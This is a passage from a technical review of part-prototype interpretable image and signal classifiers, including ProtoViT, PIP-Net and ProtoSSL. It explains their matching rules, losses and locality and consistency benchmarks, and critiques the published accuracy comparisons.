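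In Xue and colleagues' view, the global prototypes capture the appearance of the whole object and the local ones capture its parts. A comparison with a whole bird can be a legitimate reason for a decision, but the network would have to show which bird it used, and it can't do that with a learned vector that matches no particular photograph.

The second objection applies to both kinds of prototype. Xue and colleagues left projection out of ProtoPFormer because it lowered accuracy. They defend the choice by describing a prototype as an abstraction over the whole training set, which no single patch needs to match. This view is coherent, since an average of many sparrow heads might represent the species better than any one photograph.

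However, the drop in accuracy weakens that defence. If a prototype lay in the middle of a tight group of sparrow-head tokens, moving it to the nearest token would barely change its scores. A noticeable drop suggests that many prototypes were far from every real patch, which Ma and colleagues give as the likely cause. ProtoPFormer's training makes such gaps more likely because, without the cluster loss, no term directly pulls prototypes and patch tokens together.

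ProtoPFormer's explanations still show a training image beside each prototype, as ProtoPNet's do. But the model calculates with a different vector from the image's, and nothing limits how far apart the two can be. Ma and colleagues make a similar complaint about ViT-NeT, saying its description lacks detail about how its stored examples are established. Their own transformer network, ProtoViT, restores projection.

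## ProtoViT: prototypes matched to groups of transformer tokens

Ma and colleagues presented ProtoViT at NeurIPS 2024. Besides restoring projection, they wanted prototypes that could change shape between images, as in Deformable ProtoPNet, but without fractional offsets. A ProtoViT prototype therefore consists of four vectors, called sub-prototypes, and the head matches each to a whole patch token.

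### Matching four tokens at a time

The backbone (DeiT or CaiT, fine-tuned during training) outputs a class token and a 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens. The head then takes five steps for each prototype.

1. It subtracts the class token from every patch token: $z_i=z_i^{\mathrm{patch}}-z^{\mathrm{class}}$.
2. It computes the cosine between each sub-prototype and each of the 196 differences.
3. It picks the pair with the highest cosine and sets that sub-prototype and that token aside.
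4. It repeats step 3 with the remaining sub-prototypes, but considers only tokens next to the one it picked last, including diagonal neighbours.
5. It adds up the four cosines, which gives a score between −4 and 4.

As in ProtoPNet, each class has ten prototypes, and a linear layer turns their scores into class scores. Ma and colleagues chose four sub-prototypes because four tokens cover the same area of the photograph as one position in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid. Using five or six barely changed accuracy on CUB (85.33% and 85.26%, compared with 85.37% for four).

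ProtoViT's adjacency mask limits each prototype to neighbouring tokens, so all of its parts match the same area of the image. In a photograph of a least tern, a version without the mask matched part of a beak prototype to the beak and the rest to the feet, which are also slim. The table below gives invented cosine similarities for a similar case. Tokens not shown score lower.

| Token | Row, column | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 |
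|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak tip | 5, 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Beak base | 5, 4 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Forehead | 4, 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Cheek | 5, 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Foot | 11, 6 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The highest cosine is 0.90, between piece 1 and the beak tip, so these are matched first. The beak base is the only other token in the table that touches the beak tip, and piece 2 fits it best, at 0.70. The forehead and the cheek are next to the beak base, and the best remaining pair is piece 3 with the forehead, at 0.75. Piece 4 is then matched to the cheek, at 0.68. The four cosines add up to 3.03.

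Without the adjacency mask, piece 2 would have matched the foot with a score of 0.82, and the total would have been 3.15. This match is less sensible but scores higher than the masked one, so a high score alone doesn't show that the four pieces belong together.

The greedy method also doesn't always find the best match. If pieces 1 and 2 swapped tokens, they would score 0.88 and 0.85 instead of 0.90 and 0.70, and the total would rise to 3.16. More seriously, the first pick fixes the location of the whole group. If piece 1 had scored 0.91 on the foot, the other three pieces would have had to match the water around it. If they scored 0.3 each, the total would be only 1.81, even though the group on the head was still available. ProtoPNet avoids this because it compares complete scores at every position before choosing one.

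### Coherence, pruning and projection

Nothing in the matching rule makes the four pieces represent the same feature. Ma and colleagues add a coherence loss for this purpose:

$$L_{\mathrm{coh}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\max_{k\ne s}\;\big(1-\cos(p_j^k,p_j^s)\big)\,I_j^k I_j^s$$

$m$ is the number of prototypes, $p_j^k$ is piece $k$ of prototype $j$, and $I_j^k$ is 1 if the network keeps that piece and 0 if it drops it. The loss penalizes the least similar pair of pieces in each prototype. If that pair has a cosine similarity of 0.4, the prototype adds 0.6 to the average.

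The loss compares pieces within a single prototype, so it doesn't measure semantic coherence across images. It rewards pieces for looking alike rather than for belonging to the same body part. Four identical pieces would bring it to zero, but they would suit an evenly coloured wing better than a head with a dark crown and a pale throat. TesNet's orthonormality loss, which ProtoViT also uses, doesn't discourage identical pieces because it applies only between whole prototypes.

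ProtoViT's cluster loss is weaker than its name suggests, because for each image it requires only one of the class's 40 pieces to match one token. The other pieces must get their meaning from the coherence and classification losses.

Some features need fewer than four tokens, so a pruning stage follows the main training. Ma and colleagues freeze the rest of the network and train one number $v$ per piece. A steep sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-100v})$, turns each $v$ into a value close to 0 or 1. The objective combines cross-entropy with a much smaller coherence loss, which favours dropping pieces that differ from the others. The network then rounds the values and rescales each score to compensate for the dropped pieces. If it dropped piece 4 in the tern example, the score would be 4/3 × (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.75) = 3.13.

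Projection then replaces each prototype with its best-matching group of tokens from a training photograph. Each token corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the explanation can show those squares without enlarging a heat map. Ma and colleagues argue that projection should hardly affect accuracy if the prototypes already lie close to real tokens, but they don't report accuracy before and after it. There is therefore only indirect evidence that ProtoViT avoids the accuracy loss that led Xue and colleagues to drop projection.

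### Subtracting a vector that describes the whole image

Ma and colleagues regard the class token as roughly a weighted sum of the patch tokens. Subtracting it from each patch token should remove what all patches share and leave what distinguishes each one. This could help with the distraction problem that Xue and colleagues found in transformers, where a prototype is highly similar to patches scattered over the image, including the background.

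But the class token depends on every pixel, so subtracting it lets the background directly affect every prototype's score. Suppose the token on a beak is (3, 1) and the class token is (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the prototype (1, 0). If a different background changes the class token to (1, −1), the difference becomes (2, 2) and the similarity falls to 0.71, lowering the beak's score even though the beak and its token haven't changed.

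The subtraction could also improve locality. Attention may already have spread background information to all tokens, including the one on the beak. If the new background adds (0, 2) to both the beak's token and the class token, their difference is still (2, 0) and the cosine is still 1. Without the subtraction, the cosine between the beak's token and a prototype along (3, 1) would fall to 0.89. Which effect is stronger depends on the trained network, so it has to be measured.

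The subtraction also weakens the claim that users can see what a prototype is. Ma and colleagues criticize ProtoPFormer's global prototypes because a class token has no image region to display. After projection, however, each ProtoViT vector is a patch token minus the class token of its training photograph. The four squares shown to users represent only the patch tokens, not the class token.

### Accuracy, and the effect of cropping

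Ma and colleagues compare ProtoViT with figures that they take from Xue and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and backbone | No prototypes | ViT-NeT | ProtoPFormer | ProtoViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, DeiT-Ti | 80.57 | 81.98 | 82.26 | 82.92 |
| CUB, DeiT-S | 84.28 | 84.26 | 84.85 | 85.37 |
| CUB, CaiT-XXS-24 | 83.95 | 84.51 | 84.79 | 85.82 |
| Cars, DeiT-Ti | 86.21 | 88.41 | 88.48 | 89.02 |
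| Cars, DeiT-S | 90.06 | 91.34 | 90.86 | 91.84 |
| Cars, CaiT-XXS-24 | 90.19 | 91.54 | 91.04 | 92.40 |

ProtoViT leads in every row, but the comparison on CUB isn't fair because Ma and colleagues trained and tested ProtoViT on photographs cropped to the bird, whereas Xue and colleagues resized the full photographs. For Cars, Ma and colleagues describe how they augmented the training images but don't mention cropping.

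In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of cropping by training ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on a ResNet-50 with and without it. ProtoPool and PIP-Net, unlike ProtoPNet, let several classes share a prototype. All accuracies are percentages from the same training routine and are lower than the networks' published results.

| Network | CUB, cropped | CUB, full | Cars, cropped | Cars, full | Dogs, cropped | Dogs, full |
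|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 68.6 | 63.5 | 81.9 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| PIP-Net | 74.4 | 71.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| ProtoPool | 67.7 | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 72.1 |

On CUB, cropping added 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points and ProtoViT leads ProtoPFormer by 0.5 to 1.0, so cropping alone could explain the lead. The same caveat applies to Ma and colleagues' claim that ProtoViT outperforms the plain transformers, which also received full photographs.

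Cropping didn't improve the prototypes in the same way. On CUB, Meinert and colleagues' consistency score for ProtoPNet was 63.9 on full photographs but only 47.1 on cropped ones, and ProtoPool's fell from 54.5 to 31.3. PIP-Net's rose slightly, from 45.6 to 48.3. The first two scores may have fallen because the bird is smaller in a full photograph, so a marked region covers more of it and is more likely to include the same body part every time.

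Convolutional networks compare better with ProtoViT than Ma and colleagues suggest. Their table lists TesNet with DenseNet-161 at 92.6% on Cars, above ProtoViT's best of 92.40%. On CUB, they understate TesNet's published accuracy by about three points. They also leave out ST-ProtoPNet, which reached 86.1% on cropped CUB and 92.7% on Cars with DenseNet-161, higher than ProtoViT on any backbone. However, ProtoViT uses smaller networks. CaiT has about 12 million parameters, compared with 29 million for DenseNet-161.

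### Altering the image outside the marked region

Ma and colleagues went further than Xue and colleagues by measuring locality. They used the benchmark from Sacha, Jura and colleagues' *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph in CUB, the benchmark takes the prototype with the highest score and draws the smallest box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. It then makes small changes to the pixels outside the box over 40 rounds, each chosen to lower that prototype's score, and compares the results with the original ones. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, the results would not change.

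The benchmark has three main measures, and lower is better for all of them:

- Location change is one minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means their shared area divided by their combined area. If a box of 4 by 4 cells moves one cell sideways, the boxes share 12 cells out of 20, so the location change is 40%.
- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity falls. A drop from 4 to 3 is 25%.
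- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the tested one.

The next table combines ProtoViT's results with the benchmark's own results for older networks. ProtoViT uses DeiT-S, and the others use ResNet-34.

| Network | Location change (%) | Rank change | Activation change (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
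| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoViT | 21.68 | 1.28 | 2.92 | 85.4 | 82.8 |

ProtoViT has the smallest changes in rank, activation and accuracy, but TesNet's boxes changed location less. Ma and colleagues print ProtoViT's location change in bold as if it were the best, and omit TesNet from their list of networks that ProtoViT matched or outperformed.

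Their table also contains a copying error. Its ProtoTree row repeats ProtoPNet's values for everything except the location change, including an activation change of 23.7% and an accuracy of 76.4%. The table above uses the benchmark paper's values, 6.5% and 82.5%. The error doesn't affect the ranking, since ProtoViT still does better than ProtoTree on every measure, but it makes ProtoTree's scores look much more fragile than they were.

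Ma and colleagues mainly want to show that a transformer can be at least as local as a deep convolutional network, and the results suggest that it can. They acknowledge that misalignment can still occur in ProtoViT. However, there are three reasons not to attribute the better scores to the transformer.

Part of ProtoViT's advantage over ProtoPNet may come from its use of cosine similarity, which compares directions instead of distances. TesNet also compares directions, using the dot product. When Sacha and colleagues removed both of TesNet's special losses, its activation change fell from 3.4% to 1.6%. They concluded that its robustness probably comes from the dot product rather than from those losses.

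Second, the choice of convolutional network matters a great deal. With a VGG-16 backbone, TesNet scored 15.0% for location change, 0.9 for rank change and 1.0% for activation change, all better than ProtoViT's scores. Training had an even larger effect. When Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in half the training photographs with grey or noise, TesNet's three values on ResNet-34 fell to 9.0%, 0.4 and 0.1%, and its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.6%. The method changes only the training images, so it should work with a transformer too, but Ma and colleagues didn't try it.

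The third reason is that the benchmark may protect much more of the photograph than ProtoViT shows the user. A box around the top 10% of the map covers at least a tenth of the photograph, while ProtoViT shows at most four squares, or 2%. If Ma and colleagues drew the boxes the same way, a prototype could depend on pixels well outside its four squares without losing any points.

### What each component contributes

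Ma and colleagues also trained versions of ProtoViT without some of its components, using DeiT-S on CUB. All of them use greedy matching.

| Class token | Coherence loss | Adjacency mask | Accuracy (%) | Location change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 84.32 | 31.02 |
| Yes | No | No | 85.54 | 35.88 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 85.13 | 32.98 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 85.45 | 31.67 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 84.12 | 17.83 |
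| Yes | Yes | Yes | 85.37 | 21.68 |

The class token raises accuracy by about 1.2 points but makes the prototypes less local, worsening location change by 4 to 5 points. Ma and colleagues expected the loss of locality because the class token carries information from the whole image. The difference in location change is only slightly larger than the reported spread of 3.1 points in the complete network, but far larger than the spread in the version without the other two components.

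Without subtracting the class token, ProtoViT is slightly less accurate than the plain DeiT-S, even though it has the benefit of cropped photographs. Its reported accuracy lead on this backbone therefore depends on the subtraction.

Ma and colleagues removed the class token from the network altogether, so the effect of the subtraction alone is unknown. They also report only location change for these versions, though activation change would test more directly whether the background affects the scores through the class token.

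The coherence loss and the adjacency mask have the opposite effect. Together they reduce location change from 35.88% to 21.68%, while either one alone reduces it by only 3 to 4 points. Using both lowers accuracy by 0.17 points, which is within the variation between runs. The size of the combined reduction is surprising, because the coherence loss has a weight of 0.003 and can add at most 0.006 to the total loss.

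Ma and colleagues also compared a network with the class token to one without it. They found that the class token raised the average score of the correct class's prototypes and widened their lead over the closest wrong class. They describe this as better "saliency", but these scores measure how well the prototypes separate the classes, which is closer to accuracy than to locality.

### Whether a prototype has one meaning

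Ma and colleagues did not publish a consistency score for ProtoViT, although CUB's keypoints would have allowed one. Their evidence for semantic coherence is a set of pictures of the patches nearest to selected prototypes. One prototype marks the black face of common yellowthroats at different sizes and in different poses. Other pictures show the effect of removing a component. Without the coherence loss, one prototype mixed a myrtle warbler's wing with its belly. Without the adjacency mask, a prototype for the red feet of a pigeon guillemot also included their reflection in the water.

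Another set of pictures raises doubt about what the prototypes represent. Ma and colleagues covered the region that a prototype had matched and checked which region it matched next. A prototype for a red belly might then match a red back, for example, which they count as a reasonable alternative. That is reasonable if the prototype represents red plumage, but a prototype that represented the belly should have no good match once the belly is hidden.

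Ma and colleagues asked ten students to rate how well they understood each explanation and how confident they were, both from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two ratings for a maximum score of 16. ProtoViT averaged 13.42. The two other networks in the study, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, averaged 5.76 and 8.67, though not necessarily in that order. Most participants also ranked ProtoViT first for clarity and for coherent prototypes. However, the reported p-values of around 10⁻²⁰ are implausibly small for ten people and were probably calculated as if every rating were independent. The study also included no other transformer networks, and it measured how clear the explanations seemed, not whether they were right.

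The explanations did help in at least one case. The dataset labelled one bird a summer tanager, but ProtoViT classified it as a scarlet tanager, and the explanation highlighted its black wing. Summer tanagers don't have black wings, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the label was wrong.

### Limiting a prototype to one segment of the image

ProtoMask, which Meinert and colleagues published in October 2025, enforces locality by processing each region of a photograph separately. A segmentation model (SAM2 or SLIT) divides the photograph into regions, ProtoMask crops a box around each one, and a ResNet-50 turns each crop into a single feature vector. A prototype's score can therefore depend only on the pixels of the crop it matches, although the crop may include some background. With SAM2, ProtoMask reached 73.0% accuracy on CUB, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet on cropped birds. It reached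 79.4% on Dogs, the study's best result on that dataset, but fell slightly behind ProtoPNet on Cars (80.8% against 81.9%). Its marked regions covered far more of the bird than ProtoPNet's (42.6% against 10.1%), partly because many crops showed most of the bird instead of one part. Its prototypes had very little semantic coherence, with a consistency score of 6.1 compared with 47.1 for ProtoPNet. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation models, which rarely produced the same region in different photographs of one species.

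## PIP-Net and ProtoSSL: prototypes pretrained without labels

Self-supervision can train the backbone of a part-prototype network, as in DINO, or train the prototypes themselves before the network uses any class labels. PIP-Net and ProtoSSL both pretrain their prototypes without labels, although PIP-Net's original backbones were pretrained with labels.

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) objects to learning prototypes from class labels. In its example, a cartoon of two children belongs to one class if it contains a sun or a dog, and to the other if it contains neither. ProtoPNet's training assumes that images of one class share prototypes, so the network could learn a single prototype that matches both the sun and the dog. It would classify the cartoons correctly, but the prototype would make little sense to a person.

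### Channels as prototypes

PIP-Net uses each channel of the backbone's output (one number in each feature vector) as a prototype, instead of having separate prototype vectors. Nauta and colleagues used two convolutional backbones, ResNet-50 (2,048 channels) and the newer ConvNeXt-tiny (768 channels). The head works in three steps.

1. At every position of the grid, a softmax across the channels turns the feature vector into shares that add up to 1. The channels therefore compete, and a patch that belongs strongly to one prototype can't belong strongly to another.
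2. For each channel, the head keeps the highest share at any position. This presence score lies between 0 and 1.
3. The score of a class is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative.

Suppose the presence scores are 0.9 for a red crown, 0.8 for a striped wing and 0 for a yellow belly. A species with weights of 2, 1.5 and 0 for these parts scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.0, while a species with weights of 0, 1 and 3 scores 0.8. A feature can only add evidence, so a photograph with no familiar parts should score near zero for every class. When Nauta and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of bird photographs, a network trained on CUB wrongly accepted 8.1% of pet photographs and 1.1% of car photographs.

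PIP-Net drives most of its class weights to zero by transforming the class scores during training. An ordinary softmax turns scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1 into 98% confidence in the second class, so training gains little from removing irrelevant weights for the other two. PIP-Net first replaces each score $s$ with $\log(s^2+1)$, which lowers the confidence to 85%, so training can still gain by reducing the other scores. On CUB, more than 99% of the weights became zero.

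PIP-Net also has no projection step. To show what a channel represents, it displays the ten training patches that score highest on that channel. These patches illustrate the prototype but are not used in the calculation, whereas ProtoPNet compares each photograph with the stored features of a real patch.

### Two views of one photograph

For the first ten epochs, PIP-Net trains without class labels on pairs of views of the same photograph. According to *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta and colleagues first shear, rotate or shift the photograph, then make two versions that differ in properties such as brightness, hue or contrast. They randomly crop each version separately, keeping at least 95% of the image, so a given grid position shows roughly the same part of the photograph in both views.

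The agreement loss compares the shares $z'$ and $z''$ of the two views at every position of the $H$ by $W$ grid:

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

The table works out the loss for one patch with three prototypes.

| Case | First view | Second view | Dot product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prototypes | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.09 | 2.38 |
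| Same shares, no clear winner | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Mostly the first prototype | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Only the first prototype | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Identical views still have a loss of 1.10 if the patch is split evenly among the prototypes, so minimizing the loss requires both agreement between the views and a clear choice of prototype.

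The network could bring this loss to zero by giving every patch in every photograph to the same prototype. A further loss prevents this by adding up each prototype's presence scores $p_{b,d}$ over a batch of $B$ images:

$$L_T=-\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_{b,d}\Big)+\epsilon\Big)$$

$D$ is the number of prototypes. A prototype whose scores sum to 0.01 contributes 4.6 to the average, while one whose scores sum to 1 contributes 0.27. Above a sum of 1, the loss hardly changes, so a prototype for a rare feature adds little more to it than one for a common feature such as sky.

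After the ten epochs, PIP-Net adds the classification loss and trains for another 60. The agreement loss and the loss on unused prototypes remain active throughout.

### What agreement leaves open

Agreement between two views of one photograph doesn't guarantee that a prototype matches the same part in other photographs. Suppose prototype 1 matches the head in one photograph and the foot in the next, while prototype 2 does the reverse. The two views of each photograph still agree perfectly and both prototypes appear in the batch, so both losses are as low as if each prototype always matched the same part.

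Pretraining also teaches prototypes to ignore only the differences between the two views. Both views share the same rotation and shift, so the loss never compares an upright head with a tilted one. The hue changes may even harm bird recognition, since they train prototypes to ignore colour, which often separates species. Later training with class labels can partly correct this.

Any coherence across photographs must therefore come from elsewhere, most plausibly the backbone. If the backbone gives two birds' heads similar features, the same channel will probably be strongest on both. But Nauta and colleagues started with backbones pretrained on ImageNet and, for CUB, on iNaturalist 2017, so labelled images had already shaped these features. Later researchers avoided this by retraining PIP-Net with a DINOv2 backbone.

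### Purity, accuracy and the number of prototypes

Nauta and colleagues measured semantic coherence with a purity score based on CUB's 15 keypoints, merging left and right versions of the same part. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring images and drew a 32-by-32-pixel square around each match. Purity is the share of these squares that contain the same keypoint. If nine squares contain the beak, the purity is 0.9.

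Purity is a reasonable measure, but it is lenient for prototypes on the head, where the beak, forehead, crown and eye lie close together. A prototype whose location varies across the face could include the eye in every square and score 1. Purity also doesn't cover the prototype's weaker matches or show whether many prototypes mark the same part.

The table gives results on CUB. The purity scores are for test images, and those of the three older networks are for ResNet backbones.

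| Network | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 202 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 202 | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50, label-free stage only | – | up to 2,048 | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50, fully trained | 82.0 | 731 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-tiny, label-free stage only | – | up to 768 | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-tiny, fully trained | 84.3 | 495 | 0.93 |

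ProtoPool is the most accurate network in the table, but its prototypes are much less pure than PIP-Net's. ProtoPool also leads in accuracy on Stanford Cars, reaching 88.9% with 195 prototypes, while PIP-Net reached 88.2% with 515 prototypes on ConvNeXt and 86.5% with 669 on ResNet. Despite these totals, PIP-Net's explanations are short. On CUB with ConvNeXt, an average prediction involved ten prototypes with a presence score above 0.1, four of which counted towards the predicted class.

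Nauta and colleagues point out that PIP-Net's label-free prototypes are purer than those that older networks learned with labels, but this compares PIP-Net on ConvNeXt with older networks on ResNet. On ResNet, the label-free prototypes have a purity of only 0.29, below both ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. Switching from ResNet to ConvNeXt raises PIP-Net's purity by about 0.3 both before and after training with labels, which is more than PIP-Net's lead over ProtoPNet on ResNet. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt may help because its first layer cuts the image into patches, because it has fewer channels, or because a ResNet's last layers locate features poorly.

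Purity also rises by more than 0.3 on both backbones when training includes the class labels. Part of this rise may come from discarding prototypes. A prototype on the background has a purity of zero because its squares contain no keypoints, so removing it raises the average without improving any other prototype. If the label-free average on ConvNeXt covers all 768 prototypes, discarding 273 with zero purity would alone raise it from 0.60 to 0.93. Discarding is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since Nauta and colleagues found that the last epochs mainly improved purity and had less effect on the number of zero weights.

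Nauta and colleagues don't report results for a network trained without the label-free stage, so their experiments don't show how much that stage contributes to the final result. Such a network could conceivably reach the same purity, because the agreement loss also applies during the later training.

PIP-Net's results with ResNet have also been hard to reproduce. *Supplementary Material for A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2025) reports 76.1% accuracy on CUB using the original code, compared with the published 82.0%. Meinert and colleagues, using a ResNet-50, found that PIP-Net's consistency score was close to ProtoPNet's on cropped birds but well below it on full photographs. These results cast doubt on PIP-Net's advantage with ResNet but don't test the much better ConvNeXt version. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds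 another network on PIP-Net, also states that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes without a clear concept.

Nauta and colleagues also tested PIP-Net beyond bird datasets, training it with a ConvNeXt backbone on PartImageNet, which contains images from 158 ImageNet classes with object parts outlined. Its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for the plain backbone. Purity was 92%, but here purity meant the share of a prototype's detected patches that overlapped the same part.

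None of these results measures locality. PIP-Net marks a small square of the image, but the features at a position deep in either backbone can depend on a much larger area. The agreement loss doesn't discourage this, because both views show the same surroundings.

### ProtoSSL: a reusable bank of prototypes

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns a bank of prototypes without labels and reuses it for several classification tasks. Song and colleagues tested it on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and on sound, but not on photographs. They used convolutional backbones modelled on ResNet-18 for ECGs and Cnn14 for sound. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about birds, cars or vision transformers.

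For ECGs, the method has four steps.

1. It cuts each ten-second recording into 19 overlapping windows of one second and encodes each window separately. Every prototype's score is its highest cosine similarity to any window.
2. It trains the backbone and 1,000 prototypes together. A contrastive loss pulls together the prototype scores of two recordings from the same patient and pushes apart those of different patients. Another loss keeps the prototypes spread out.
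3. For a new task, it assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis, favouring those whose scores best separate recordings with the diagnosis from those without it. This step changes neither the prototypes nor the backbone.
4. It projects each prototype onto the most similar window from a training recording with the assigned diagnosis, then fits a logistic regression to the prototype scores.

Researchers can also fine-tune the backbone and prototypes with labels before projection. Song and colleagues describe PIP-Net as projection-based too, but it only displays real patches, while ProtoSSL uses features from real recordings in its calculations.

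Two recordings of one patient, like two photographs of one bird, differ more than two recoloured versions of one photograph, so ProtoSSL's training is a somewhat stronger test of whether a pattern recurs. But the loss doesn't require a prototype to match the same pattern in different patients, and it pushes the representations of different patients apart even if they have the same diagnosis.

The main comparison uses six ECG datasets. The scores below are macro AUROC. For a single diagnosis, AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random recording with the diagnosis above a random one without it, and macro AUROC is the average over all diagnoses. The supervised networks learn their prototypes with labels, either on the large ECG collection that ProtoSSL uses for pretraining or on the target dataset.

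| Dataset | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned | ProtoSSL, frozen | Supervised pretraining, fine-tuned | Supervised pretraining, frozen | Supervised, target data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.805 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.813 | 0.806 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.790 |
| PTB-XL | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.899 | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.883 | 0.845 | 0.858 | 0.831 | 0.862 |
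| CODE-15% | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.962 |

Fine-tuned ProtoSSL leads on every dataset, by 0.004 to 0.025 over the network trained only on the target data. The frozen version beats that network on two datasets and trails it on four. With the smallest training sets, of about 256 labelled recordings, fine-tuned ProtoSSL still leads on four datasets. On ZZU pECG the frozen version beats it (0.734 against 0.719), and on CODE-15% it scores 0.815, compared with 0.897 for frozen supervised prototypes. On sound tasks, fine-tuned ProtoSSL is best at identifying speakers, but supervised networks are better at recognising emotions and city noises.

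In a user study, seven final-year medical students judged 91.4% of the frozen ProtoSSL prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the network trained directly on PTB-XL. They also accepted more of ProtoSSL's explanations (82.9% against 67.9%). The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest possible for this test with seven people, so every participant must have favoured ProtoSSL on both measures. However, the network trained directly on PTB-XL had the higher AUROC on that dataset, 0.900 against 0.881. The study included only cases that both networks classified correctly, so it can't show whether the explanations help people notice errors.

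Song and colleagues also checked whether the prototypes kept their meaning across datasets. The assignment step often linked the same prototypes to the same diagnosis in three datasets with different patients. In all three, it linked the same prototype to right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, and that prototype's closest match in the pretraining data came from a patient with the condition. This is better evidence of semantic coherence than agreement between two recordings of one patient, but the assignment step uses labels to select suitable prototypes, and most of the 1,000 may be less coherent.

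ProtoSSL's ECG version encodes each window separately, so a prototype's score can't depend on the rest of the recording. When a vision transformer processes a whole photograph at once, the score for one patch may depend on the rest of the image, whether the prototypes were learned with or without labels.

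## Six prototype methods on the same DINO and DINOv2 backbones

Most of the comparisons so far are between networks that differ in backbone, cropping, training and prototypes, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a better score. Zhu and colleagues removed one of these differences by training six prototype heads on the same self-supervised transformers. Their results on CUB show that a network can classify accurately even when very few of its prototypes are semantically coherent. With a DINOv2 backbone, ProtoPNet classified 88.16% of the test photographs correctly, although only 1.30% of its prototypes (13 out of 1,000) consistently matched one body part.

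### How the three scores work

Huang, Xue and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProtoPFormer, introduced the consistency and stability scores in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. Both scores depend on which annotated parts a prototype marks. To find these parts, Huang and colleagues enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph, centre a 72 by 72 pixel box on the highest value, and check which of CUB's 15 keypoints fall inside. For prototype $j$ and photograph $x$, this gives a list $o_j(x)$ with a 1 for each keypoint inside the box and a 0 for each of the others.

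The consistency score uses the test photographs $I_j$ of the prototype's own class. For each part $i$, it takes the share of photographs with the part in the box, counting only photographs where the part is visible ($u_i(x)=1$):

$$a_{j,i}=\frac{\sum_{x\in I_j}o_{j,i}(x)}{\sum_{x\in I_j}u_i(x)},\qquad S_{\mathrm{con}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\big\{\max_i a_{j,i}\ge 0.8\big\}$$

A prototype is consistent if at least one part reaches 80%, and the score is the share of the $M$ prototypes that are consistent. The stability score adds random noise $\xi$ to each photograph and records how often the whole list stays the same:

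$$S_{\mathrm{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbb 1\big\{o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\big\}$$

Suppose a species has ten test photographs and four prototypes.

| Prototype | Part with the highest share | In the box / visible | Share | Consistent | Photographs with an unchanged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | crown | 9 / 10 | 0.90 | yes | 8 |
| B | tail | 6 / 8 | 0.75 | no | 7 |
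| C | left wing | 4 / 5 | 0.80 | yes | 5 |
| D | none | – | 0 | no | 10 |

Two of the four prototypes are consistent, so the consistency score is 50%. The stability score is (8 + 7 + 5 + 10) / 40, or 75%.

Prototype D always marks the background, so its list contains only zeros with or without noise, and its stability score is perfect. Prototype C counts as consistent even though the left wing is visible in only half of the photographs and the prototype could mark anything in the rest.

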